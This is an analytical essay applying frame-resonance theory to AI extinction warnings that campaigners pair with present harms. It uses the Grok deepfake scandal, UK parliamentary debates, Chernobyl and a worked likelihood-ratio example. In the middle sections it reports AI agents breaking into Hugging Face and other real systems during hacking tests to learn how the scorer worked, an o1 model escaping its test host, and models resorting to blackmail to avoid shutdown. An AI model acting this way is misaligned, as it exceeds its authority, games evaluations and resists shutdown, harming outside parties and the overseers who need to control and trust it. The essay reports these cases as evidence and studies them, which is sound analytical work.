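# Frame resonance and the credibility of AI extinction claims placed beside present harms

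## What frame resonance is, and two predictions about AI warnings

In the sociology of social movements, a frame is an interpretation of events, including what the problem is, who is to blame, and what people should do about it. Frame resonance is how far a frame convinces its audience and matters to them. Sociologists took up the idea in the late 1980s to explain why some campaign messages catch on and others don't. Campaigners who warn that AI could end the human species are a new case for them to study, because many put the warning beside harms that people can already see.

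Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition page from the autumn of 2026, is a good example. The online video creators behind it, who claim more than 300 million subscribers, ask how many scams, deepfakes and undermined elections there have to be. (A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did.) On the same page, they write that AI could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity and "could also be the last," which clearly implies extinction without using the word. The petition calls for a global slowdown, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

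Many others now campaign this way. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez complains of sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electric bills, then of the "existential harm" AI poses to society. The release also mentions a race to build an AI "that destroys the planet." In Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organizers of the October 20 walkout write that the people building AI think it "could kill us all," and immediately add that those people are destroying jobs and wrecking the climate.

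Two rival predictions address how mentioning present harms alongside the extinction warning affects belief in it. The first, carry-over, is that hearing about a present harm makes people more likely to believe that AI could kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* uses this logic. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, lists misinformation, bias and an arms race in autonomous weapons, and then adds, "But there is worse to come." A reader who accepts the listed harms is meant to find the extinction warning easier to believe.

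The rival prediction, the grievance reading, is that people hear the extinction claim as one more complaint about AI, like those about electric bills and stolen artwork, and believe it no more than before. Some people inside the movement worry about this. After a London march that the campaign group PauseAI held with another organization, an attendee wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the day had mostly been about "Billionaire Tech CEOs Bad," despite its stated purpose, and that they would be sad to have gone if the press covered it that way.

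The two predictions could each hold for different listeners. Mentioning present harms might also have no effect on belief in extinction claims, and anyone testing the question has to allow for that result.

### Frames and their three tasks

Scholars of social movements borrowed the word "frame" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it in 1974 for the "schemata of interpretation" that let people recognize and label what goes on around them. Robert Benford and David Snow, two of the scholars who adapted the term, reviewed the resulting literature in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000). They describe activists as building frames on purpose, to win supporters, gain the sympathy of bystanders and weaken opponents. Often activists try to persuade people that a condition they took for bad luck is an injustice.

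Activists building a frame have three tasks. They must name the problem and the culprit (diagnosis), propose a remedy or at least a plan of attack (prognostic framing), and call people to act, which means giving them a reason to do something themselves rather than just agree. On the Team Human page, the diagnosis is that a handful of companies are racing to build a technology they don't fully understand, with no oversight. The remedy is a slowdown through international agreements, and the call to act is a form with a button.

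People who agree on a problem can still disagree about who caused it. Benford found the peace groups of the 1980s bitterly divided over whether to blame the nuclear threat on capitalism, the defense industry, runaway technology, a decline in morality or one of the superpowers. According to some of the research that Benford and Snow review, a diagnosis also tends to narrow the remedies that look reasonable. Two AI campaigns that each focus on one kind of harm fit that pattern. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* presents extinction as the problem and a ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work) as the remedy. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, an invitation to a London march in December, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as the problems, does not mention extinction, and calls for democratic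 oversight and regulation.

A campaigner who merges the two diagnoses needs a remedy that suits both, which is hard to find. Halting the training of more powerful models would leave today's image generators running, and a law against sexual deepfakes would do nothing about superintelligence.

The sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht compared two West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s and proposed that the more problems a frame covers, the more social groups activists can address with it and the more people they can mobilize. But they added a condition, quoted by Benford and Snow, that people must be able to see the problems as "plausibly connected to one another." Deepfakes and extinction both involve AI, and the dispute between carry-over and the grievance reading is mostly about whether that connection is enough.

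### The six conditions of resonance

Snow and Benford set out the core of the theory in a 1988 paper, and most people cite the version in the 2000 review. In that version, resonance depends on two interacting sets of factors, the frame's credibility and its salience, or how much it matters to its audience. Credibility consists of frame consistency, empirical credibility and the credibility of the messenger. Salience consists of centrality, experiential commensurability and narrative fidelity.

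*Frame consistency* is agreement among a group's claims, and between its claims and its conduct. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, claimed to practice nonviolent direct action but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition. A 1997 study concluded that this mismatch limited the group's prospects of wider support.

A frame has *empirical credibility* when people can point to something in the world and read it as evidence for the frame's claim, whether or not the claim is true. Chinese students calling for democracy in 1989 could point to Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union as evidence that a communist state could change. Benford and Snow also cite the Heaven's Gate group, whose members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft was following a comet, and who saw the comet as evidence for that belief. According to the theory, the more such evidence people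 find believable, the wider the frame's appeal, though the evidence only has to persuade the people the activists are trying to reach.

*Messenger credibility* is whether the audience regards the speakers as knowledgeable and sincere. Benford and Snow emphasize status and expertise. In the 1980s, peace groups brought in former defense insiders to speak at their rallies and press conferences, including an admiral and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers.

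*Centrality* is how much the values and concerns in a frame matter in the audience's lives. People hold their values in a rough order, and a campaign should move them more if it appeals to one near the top. The review's example is conservative Protestants organizing against pornography.

*Experiential commensurability* refers to whether a frame fits people's everyday experience. Czech women in the 1990s had spent the previous decade under a communist state that made them do paid work in the name of equality, on top of the housework. When feminists later offered them equality as a goal, many rejected it because their own experience counted against it.

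A frame has *narrative fidelity* when it fits the stories and assumptions of the audience's culture. The Chinese student protesters of 1989 expected the government to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they kept their demands reformist and acted in ways that matched traditional Chinese stories of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community.

The evidence for the six conditions is uneven. Benford and Snow qualify the prediction for each one with the word "hypothetically." They report many studies supporting narrative fidelity, some supporting experiential commensurability, little research on frame consistency, and no direct test of how much centrality contributes to successful mobilization. They also don't say how much weight each condition carries, so the theory makes no prediction about a message that does well on one and badly on another.

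When one message makes two claims, the conditions apply to each claim separately. If a warning mentions deepfakes and extinction, the deepfake claim fits everyday experience, but that doesn't make the extinction claim fit too. Carry-over requires some of the deepfake claim's credibility to transfer to the extinction claim, and neither the 1988 nor the 2000 scheme guarantees that it will.

### The extinction claim and the harms beside it

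The extinction claim is that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people, usually after escaping human control. Its proponents argue roughly as follows. Companies are racing to build systems smarter than any person, and nothing limits AI to human-level intelligence. Engineers train these systems rather than design them piece by piece, so they can't inspect what a system is planning. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) attributes this part of the case to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that the goals a system picks up in training will stop mattering once it can rewrite itself. A system that ended up with goals incompatible with human survival would have the means to pursue them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, mentions engineered viruses,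 cyberattacks and sowing chaos just by talking to people. The race also makes it hard for any one company to stop.

Proponents disagree widely about the odds. Hinton said a 10% chance within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% over the same period, in a post that Irreplaceable reproduces. Yudkowsky won't give a percentage, but says that if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods, everyone dies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* also covers catastrophes that don't start with a machine escaping control, such as pandemics that people deliberately engineer with AI, and wars that escalate because of autonomous weapons.

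In 2023 the most prominent version of the claim stood apart from present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." According to its preamble, the statement was kept short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks when so many others were under discussion. The separation was incomplete even then, since in the center's accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, urged governments to confront the threat to human existence while they grappled with misinformation and malicious use. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter against superintelligence that put several concerns into one list. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call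 for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the letter's preamble ran from economic obsolescence through the loss of freedom and dignity to "potential human extinction."

A present harm is one that is already happening and that somebody can document. The ones that campaigners bring up most often are these:

- Sexual deepfakes of women and children, along with scams and political fakes.
- Chatbots and young people. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, parents described teenagers who took their own lives after long conversations with chatbots, as The National's *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (2026) reported. Senator Sanders used the same event to promise a bill banning superintelligence that might slip out of human control.
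- Chatbots that give dangerous answers. In Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, the campaign group says popular ones produced self-harm content and helped users plan school shootings.
- Work. Artists object to AI copies of their style, and the Office of Senator Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* includes companies that let AI decide whom to hire, promote or discipline.
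- Surveillance, and the electricity and water that data centers use.

Most of these descriptions come from people campaigning against the harm, and some are better documented than others. Job loss is the hardest to pin down. Irreplaceable describes AI companies as already destroying jobs, while Sanders warned at the assembly that the boom "could lead to" disruption. A newer kind of incident is also hard to classify. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. That is a present harm, but it looks much more like the beginning of the extinction story than a deepfake does.

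### Believing, worrying, ranking, acting

Whether the message worked depends on which of four outcomes is meant, and people who argue about AI campaigns often switch between them.

Believing the extinction claim, in the sense of thinking it true or reasonably likely, is different from worrying about it. Someone might accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction and feel little, or lie awake over a scenario they consider far-fetched. *The Mind and Heart of Resonance* (Giorgi, 2017) draws a related distinction between cognitive resonance, which rests on an audience's beliefs and understandings, and emotional resonance, which rests on its feelings and aspirations.

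People can believe in a danger and worry about it, yet still rank it well below rent and health care when a pollster asks what matters most. Pollsters call this rank the issue's salience. The term is broader in Benford and Snow's scheme, but the pollsters' sense is the useful one for reading polls.

Movement scholars have long distinguished agreeing with a cause from acting on it by signing, marching, donating or changing a vote. Benford and Snow describe moving people from agreement to action as getting them "from the balcony to the barricades," and fear does not reliably do this. When Benford studied the nuclear disarmament movement, he found that the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less they themselves felt able to do anything about it. They compensated by talking about duty. So a message could raise worry and reduce action at the same time.

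Evidence from 2026 shows how easily the outcomes can be confused. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) reports polling in which 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI." Almost nobody opposes this principle, and even a person who considers the extinction claim nonsense could agree with it. The figure also doesn't measure rank.

The other is the joint London march of February 2026. According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, about 300 people attended at its peak, or 500 over the whole day by one organizer's count, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. That is a real increase in action, though a tiny one by London standards. But attendance is a nearly worthless measure of belief in extinction, because the organizers deliberately gathered people with different concerns. PauseAI's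 chief executive told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything."

Carry-over and the grievance reading are both predictions about belief, but the grievance reading leaves room for other outcomes, such as protest turnout, to rise. A broad list of complaints might draw people who would never have come for extinction alone and who leave doubting it as much as before. Campaigners who only want a pause might accept that result, but those who need politicians to plan specifically for superintelligence probably shouldn't.

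### The circularity objection

The main objection to the theory comes from one of its founders. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, complained that he and his colleagues tended to "work backward from successful mobilization to the framings activists proffered" and then assume that the framings had caused the success. They credited frames that seemed to suit the audience and rarely studied frames that had failed. He conceded that the field had not shown that frames affect mobilization at all.

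The same problem could arise with AI warnings. If the Team Human petition collected ten million signatures, an analyst could say that it resonated because deepfakes tied the warning to everyday experience. If it collected nine thousand, the analyst could say that the extinction claim was too abstract and weakened the rest of the message. Both explanations sound plausible, but the only evidence for either would be the number of signatures it's supposed to explain. An audience of 300 million subscribers would also be enough to explain a large total, whether or not the frame resonated.

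A frame can succeed for reasons other than its fit with the culture. Benford and Snow discuss a study of the American civil rights movement by the sociologist Steve Valocchi, which found that the "rights frame" won out because of which organizations controlled the funding and which ones political elites favored or repressed, not because it suited the culture best. Anyone reasoning backward from the movement's achievements would have credited resonance. The Czech study is valuable because it examines a frame that failed, and Benford and Snow could find few such studies.

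The objection is good, but it applies more to a habit of researchers than to the six conditions. Researchers can address it by specifying the conditions before they measure the outcome. Benford wanted them to ask under what conditions people come to believe a version of reality, to include failures, and to define their terms tightly enough for others to measure. He quoted an old challenge from the sociologist William Gamson, who wondered whether one could teach frame analysis to "a conscientious clod" or only to people with a gift for it.

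Any careful person could test the theory on AI warnings. They would write three messages, one with the extinction claim alone, one with present harms alone and one with both. One group of people would rate each message on the six conditions, answering questions such as whether it fits anything they have met themselves, whether they trust the people saying it and whether they can point to anything that would be a sign of it. The tester would then write down which message should produce the most belief in extinction, show the messages at random to a second group, and measure belief, worry, rank and willingness to act separately. If the combined message rates higher on the conditions but produces no more belief than the extinction claim alone, carry-over has failed, which counts against the theory.

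Terence McDonnell, Christopher Bail and Iddo Tavory argued in 2017 that resonance arises when a message helps people work through a problem they face, rather than from a fixed match between message and audience. This idea is promising for combined AI warnings, since a parent worried about a child's chatbot has a problem, though it's an open question whether hearing about extinction helps with it. But this account can become circular as easily as the older one, because after any success an analyst can pick some problem and say the message helped with it. Researchers can avoid this by asking people what their problems are before showing them the message.

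## Empirical credibility: what a deepfake is evidence of

A claim can have empirical credibility, as Benford and Snow define it, without good evidence. Warnings that put deepfakes beside extinction therefore raise two separate questions: whether someone who sees a deepfake will take it as a sign that AI could kill everyone, and whether they would be right to.

An event gives a claim real support when it is more likely to happen if the claim is true than if the claim is false. A wet street usually supports the claim that it rained overnight. If the city washes the street every morning, the wetness is no evidence of rain. A visitor who doesn't know about the washing will still believe it rained, but has only apparent support for that belief. A campaign can rely on apparent support for quite a while, until an opponent points out that the evidence would have appeared even if the claim were false.

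Snow and Benford never quite settled whether empirical credibility requires real support from evidence or only apparent support. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), quote them as writing that only the interpretation of events matters and then, almost immediately, that "it is easier to construct an evidential base for some claims than for others." Gamson complained that they stayed grounded in conventional science while embracing a theory in which people construct reality. That complaint seems fair, and the distinction matters for AI warnings because deepfakes appear to support them much more than they actually do.

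### The four premises of carry-over

Campaigners rarely explain why a deepfake should make extinction easier to believe. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The present harm is real.
2. The harm has a cause in common with the route to extinction.
3. The audience can see the common cause.
4. The cause grows as AI becomes more capable, or at least doesn't shrink.

If deepfakes and extinction risk have no common cause, a deepfake is just another bad thing about AI, which is how the grievance reading predicts people will hear it. If they have a common cause but nobody notices it, deepfakes are sound evidence but won't change anyone's mind. If that cause fades as the technology improves, deepfakes are a problem of AI's early years.

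The Grok scandal of January 2026 is a useful case for testing these premises, because it broke while British legislators were debating superintelligence.

### The Grok scandal

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, runs inside his social network X. After Musk announced an image-editing feature in December 2025, users found that they could reply to anyone's photograph, tag Grok and type something like "put her in a bikini," and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. According to BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)*, within a week Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "undressing" images an hour, while the five biggest deepfake pornography sites together averaged 79. Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting* cites a Reuters check on January 3 that found 102 public requests for bikini edits in ten minutes, mostly aimed at young women.

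TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), a letter from British MPs with 48 signatures, cites an estimate of three million photorealistic sexualized images and adds that thousands appeared to be of children. A House of Commons motion, UK Parliament's *Grok AI generation and dissemination of sexually explicit and non-consensual images* (2026), mentions children as young as 10. The three million figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns on the issue, but even if it were ten times too high, the harm would be real and enormous, so the first premise holds.

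### Both are AI

The simplest proposed common cause is the technology itself. Grok's image editor is AI and a superintelligence would be too, so trouble with the first seems to foreshadow trouble with the second. This is the weakest version of the argument, and probably the one most people hear when a campaigner mentions both.

Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design*, notes that deepfakes have been widely accessible since 2017 and that people began making sexual images of women with them almost at once. By 2019, 96% of the deepfakes online were pornographic. No AI system in 2017 was close to escaping human control, so the harm doesn't require the kind of capability that the extinction claim is about. X mainly made the process more convenient, because anyone could make the images with a short reply and the social network distributed them.

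Deepfakes could still support the extinction claim a little for somebody who thinks computers can't do anything impressive. But by 2026 it was well known that they can, and deepfakes aren't evidence either way on the doubts that better-informed sceptics have. In a House of Lords debate on January 8, the Green peer Baroness Bennett said that growing numbers of experts doubt large language models can reach human-level intelligence without at least some physical embodiment, and she called much of the talk about it hype (Hansard, 2026).

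### The same companies and the same regulators

The behavior of institutions is a better candidate for what the deepfakes are evidence of. The extinction argument depends partly on companies racing one another and on governments failing to stop them, and both happened with Grok. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Guardrails Collapse* describes an industry that went in two years from a cautious research culture to a commercial arms race, with fewer safety checks and smaller oversight teams. It treats Grok as the most visible result. According to CTO Magazine's *Grok AI scandal*, several people left X's safety team in the weeks before the images spread.

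Advocates who moved from present harms to superintelligence that January mostly did so by questioning whether institutions were ready. On January 26, during Lords questions on superintelligent AI, Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers how they could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not even published a consultation on AI law, despite "the harmful activities of stand-alone AI bots." Three days later, in a debate on a moratorium, Lord Stevenson said there were real doubts about whether Ofcom, the communications regulator, could meet its present duties, "let alone take on ASI" (artificial superintelligence) (Hansard, 2026). He did not support a moratorium and wanted ministers to confirm that they wouldn't suppress the technology.

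Baroness Kidron gave the clearest statement of the common cause in the January 8 debate. She argued that AI will evade control because people have designed systems in which nobody is responsible and nobody can intervene in time, not because it suddenly becomes clever. If she's right, a company that lets its chatbot digitally undress strangers is showing the same weakness that would allow a worse failure. Her example, though, was the government's dependence on American software suppliers.

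Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose work helped lay the foundations of modern AI, drew a similar lesson from Grok. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) summarizes a Guardian article of January 15 in which he called the industry "too unconstrained" and said that companies were deploying powerful systems without the guardrails society needs. On the same day, Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin." The two statements are compatible because he learned about companies from Grok and about whether engineers could make a powerful system safe from his research.

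The institutional link provides uneven support, because regulators have a mixed record. Expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that victims had raised concerns before January, but the issue drew wide attention only after users generated images that sexualized minors and showed the Princess of Wales in a bikini. Governments then moved fairly fast. Ofcom made "urgent contact" with Musk. By January 12 it had opened a formal investigation, according to Woman & Home's *Are you at risk of being ‘digitally stripped’*, and X announced restrictions under pressure from several countries. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that the European Commission could fine X 6% of its annual revenue, and that a 2025 American law had already made it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images without the subject's consent.

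So the regulators did act, but late. When rules on deepfakes come late, the people in the pictures have already suffered terrible harm, but a government can still tighten the rules afterwards, which it couldn't do after extinction. Baroness Foster made this point in the January 29 debate when she warned against "scrambling with retroactive fixes" and compared AI to social media, where governments waited until the damage was done. A regulator that acts only after a scandal is evidence for one step of the extinction argument, that nobody would stop a dangerous system before its release, but it isn't evidence that the system would be dangerous in the first place.

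Another problem is that hurried companies and governments that lag behind them cause a great many harms, including plenty that have nothing to do with computers. The more kinds of harm a cause explains, the less we can learn about extinction in particular from any one instance. Someone who already assumed that technology companies cut corners learned little from the Grok case.

### A system acting outside its instructions

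The extinction claim is usually about AI escaping human control, but Grok's image editor did harm under the control of the men who asked for the pictures, producing roughly what they typed. A tool that too readily carries out harmful requests poses a different danger from one that pursues something nobody asked for, and it calls for different remedies.

The best reply is that Grok did break the platform's rules. According to the Commons motion, the images spread "despite platform safeguards and stated policies," and if a company can't make its own system follow its own policy, that sounds like the beginnings of a control problem. It would be one if xAI had tried hard and failed. But a company that puts few limits on a feature, doesn't add more while complaints arrive, and announces new ones when governments threaten it looks more unwilling than unable. If the new restrictions had failed despite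 a serious effort, that would have been better evidence about control than all the earlier images.

People who argue for the extinction claim full-time seem to see the difference. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, lists "clear early indicators" that AI is hard to control. Grok is the first item, but the memo doesn't mention the undressing images. It uses a 2025 episode in which xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. Musk tinkered with the instructions without success and complained that the problem lay deeper in the model.

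Grok's two scandals therefore differ greatly in their value as evidence about extinction risk. The undressing images hurt far more people, but the MechaHitler episode is more informative because the developer got behavior that it hadn't asked for and couldn't easily remove. Even that episode supports MIRI's argument imperfectly, since Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated," which is closer to obedience than to rebellion.

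Supporters of a ban made the same choice in the Lords. ControlAI helped to prepare the debates on January 8 and January 29, and no speaker in either mentioned Grok, although the scandal was in the news. To illustrate loss of control, three peers cited experiments in which an AI resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, makes the distinction explicit in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, writing that "the AI systems themselves are threats, not just humans." His example is an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security holes on its own.

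### Whether the cause grows with capability

Even if the institutional link is sound, the argument still depends on the weakness lasting until AI is powerful enough to kill people on a large scale. The advocates have a decent case that it will. Officials can at least check compliance with a rule about bikini pictures, but Lord Clement-Jones told the January 29 debate that Britain's approach, which regulates the uses of AI sector by sector, can't work on something more intelligent than the regulator.

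The race among companies may also get worse as the prize grows. But governments don't treat all dangers alike. They inspect nuclear reactors much more closely than photo-editing software, and a government that was slow to act on sexual deepfakes might act faster on a system that its own security services fear. By January 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models for dangerous capabilities. But it had only advisory powers, as Clement-Jones pointed out, and it needed the companies' agreement to get access. The growth premise is plausible for the race and uncertain for regulators. It fails for the deepfakes themselves, since the worst surge so far came from putting an existing kind of tool inside a social network.

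### The agents that broke in

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 bear directly on control. In July, agents in a hacking test run by OpenAI broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

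Anthropic had a similar embarrassment. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company's models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

The big difference from Grok is that no user had asked for any of this. In pursuing their goal, the agents attacked people who had no part in the test. If anything, METR's finding about motive makes the case more relevant to the extinction argument, which doesn't depend on machines hating anyone. Business Today explains the worry that a capable system could treat people as an obstacle to whatever it is trying to achieve, and 700 agents attacking a company to learn how a test is graded is a small version of that. The motive is reassuring in one respect, since METR's account involves no plan to gain power or survive.

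Sceptics can argue that the test set-ups were at fault. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and the barrier around it leaked, so an agent that hacked the wrong target may show little more than that engineers contained the test badly. MIRI's memo describes an earlier case with the same ambiguity. In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise, but one of the target servers failed to start. The model looked around, got into the program hosting the test, and used it to obtain the secret file. MIRI counts this as a sign of AI cheating, but it also mentions that two flaws in the test made it possible, and a sceptic could fairly say that the model found a clever solution to a faulty exercise. The blackmail experiments are open to a similar complaint, because the researchers built an artificial situation in which bad behavior was the only way for the model to reach its goal or avoid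 replacement.

The sceptics are right that a leaky test makes a break-in much less surprising. But the leak doesn't fully explain why the agents kept going once they got out. Engineers will also misconfigure things when the systems are more dangerous, so their mistakes are evidence about how carefully companies handle AI. Blaming the set-up therefore makes part of the incident evidence for the institutional link instead of the control link.

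None of this shows that AI could kill everyone. Breaking into a computer company is some evidence that AI agents will exceed their authority, but whether they could cause human extinction is a separate question. According to Business Today's summary of an MIT Technology Review analysis, one contributor sees no realistic pathway from present-day capabilities to extinction, while another is more cautious because developments that once sounded speculative have become plausible.

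### Putting numbers on the three links

A short calculation makes the differences clearer. Take the extinction claim in a strong form, that AI will kill nearly everyone, and imagine a listener who gives it a 5% chance. Those are odds of 1 to 19. For each new piece of evidence, the listener estimates how likely it would be if the claim were true, and divides that by how likely it would be if the claim were false. The result is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds:

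new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

All the inputs in this table are invented. Nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes are widespread | 99% | 99% | 1 | 5% |
| Regulators fail to prevent a foreseeable AI harm | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | about 5.9% |
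| An AI agent seriously exceeds its authority | 40% | 20% | 2 | about 9.5% |

Doubling odds of 1:19 gives 2:19, or 2 chances in 21, which is the roughly 9.5% in the last row. The deepfake row doesn't change because men would be using image generators to make fake nudes of their classmates whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

Readers can substitute their own inputs. A sceptic about the test set-ups might say that a hacking agent behind a leaky barrier was likely to get out whatever the long-run danger of AI, and put the chance of escape at 90% if that danger is real and 80% if it is not. The ratio then falls to about 1.1 and belief ends up at about 5.6%, lower than after the regulatory failure. Most of the argument about Hugging Face is over these two probabilities.

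The calculation also implies that if failed regulation is evidence for the extinction claim, successful regulation must be evidence against it. With the same invented inputs, success has a 40% chance if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 and belief drops to about 4%. A campaigner who cites Ofcom's slowness in December should also count X's retreat in January, though hardly anyone does.

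Ten more deepfakes, or three million, would leave the listener at 5%, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1. Benford and Snow's theory predicts that more pieces of believable evidence widen a frame's appeal. The theory and the calculation can both be correct, because the theory is about what convinces people and the calculation is about what should convince them. We would need experiments to find out whether real audiences behave like this careful listener. But if belief in extinction does rise with each new deepfake, the rise comes from repetition or a mood about AI, not from the deepfakes' value as evidence.

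Even evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1 can mislead people who simply count it. Ten regulatory failures at 1.2 each would raise the listener's probability from 5% to about 25% if they were independent. But once an underpowered regulator has failed, a second failure by the same regulator under the same law is roughly what anyone would expect, so it adds little. A campaign that collects forty stories about Ofcom therefore has perhaps as much evidence as two or three independent stories would provide.

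The starting point matters too. Someone who gives extinction one chance in a thousand and accepts the ratio of 2 for the agents ends up at two in a thousand, and will reasonably feel that little has changed. Someone who starts at 30% and accepts the same ratio ends up at about 46%. Although they agree on the weight of the evidence, their estimates are now further apart in percentage points.

### Why Chernobyl moved some countries and not others

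An audience also has to see the common cause, and for that the politics around an event may matter more than the event itself. Koopmans and Duyvendak tested this with the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which spread radiation over much of Europe. If alarming events persuade people by themselves, neighboring countries should have reacted in similar ways. They counted anti-nuclear protests reported in national newspapers in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and found a large rise only in West Germany. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations. In France, the number of protests rose slightly but participation didn't, and Dutch protest did not change.

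Average radiation doses differed among the four countries, but nobody could measure them reliably in the first weeks. Parts of France recorded up to four hundred times the normal level. People couldn't see or feel the radiation, so they depended on authorities and the press to learn what had happened. The paper quotes an account of a Rhine bridge where officials on the German side kept children off the grass and left the lettuces in the ground, while officials on the French side declared very similar lettuces harmless.

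Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to political opportunity, the chances a political system gives a movement to achieve something. Germans were already fighting over a nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated against it less than a month before the accident. The Social Democrats opposed the plant, and state and local governments contradicted the federal government's assurances about safety. In France, every major party supported nuclear power, and the state could suggest with little challenge that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters little to oppose.

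Koopmans and Duyvendak also challenged empirical credibility directly. If visible evidence makes a frame convincing, anti-nuclear feeling should have been strongest in the countries with the most reactors around. By 1988, France got 70% of its electricity from nuclear power and Belgium 66%, yet the movement had been least successful with the public in those two countries. In Denmark, which had no nuclear power, the share of people who found its risks unacceptable exceeded the share who found it worthwhile by 49 percentage points in 1987. They concluded that public opinion had followed the movements' success. People took a movement's success in stopping reactors as proof that reactors were a problem, and many came to accept reactors that were built despite opposition.

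The claim about opinion is weaker than the one about protest. It rests on two rounds of polling in eight countries, nine years apart, with Chernobyl in between, so the order of cause and effect is hard to establish. Britain only partly fits the pattern. Still, the protest data are hard to reconcile with the idea that a shocking event is what persuades people. They fit the recollection of an interviewee in Clean Energy Wire that Germany's existing movement had its own sources of information, and that people even went out with Geiger counters. The interviewee also thinks Chernobyl did less to spur debate in Germany than elsewhere, which makes sense if Germans had already been debating for years. Kalmbach compared two countries with similar nuclear histories and found that official reactions in 1986 were alike but later debates about the disaster's impact differed.

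Similarly, politicians in several countries treated the same kind of pictures from Grok as evidence for whatever they were already discussing. Fortune (2026) reported that Wlodzimierz Czarzasty, the speaker of Poland's parliament, used them to argue for a digital safety law that needed the president's support, and said he would almost like Grok to undress him too. The British government told the Lords, in a statement recorded in Hansard's *Social Media* (2026), that people must feel confident about AI to seize its benefits, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson ControlAI would draw.

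More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence, which made Britain the most likely place for someone to read the Grok deepfakes as a sign of worse to come. But Britain also had an Online Safety Act, a regulator that could issue fines, and a long-running argument about whether either was strong enough. When the 48 MPs wrote to the technology secretary in February, they used the heading of their letter to ask for preventative regulation of sexualized imagery.

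## Experiential commensurability: harms people have met and harms nobody has

After Chernobyl, Europeans needed officials and newspapers to tell them what had happened. A parent whose teenager talks to a chatbot until three in the morning relies less on such accounts, so a warning about chatbots has experiential commensurability for that parent, meaning that it fits what the parent has experienced. Snow and Benford, whom Ketelaars quotes in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (2016), had a political reason for this condition. They wrote that putting an issue in terms only a few people can follow would "reduce potential participants to spectators."

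Nobody has lived through human extinction, so the extinction claim fails this condition almost completely. When a campaigner puts it beside deepfakes, chatbots or layoffs, those familiar harms may make extinction feel more familiar too, or they may not.

### Three neighboring ideas from psychology

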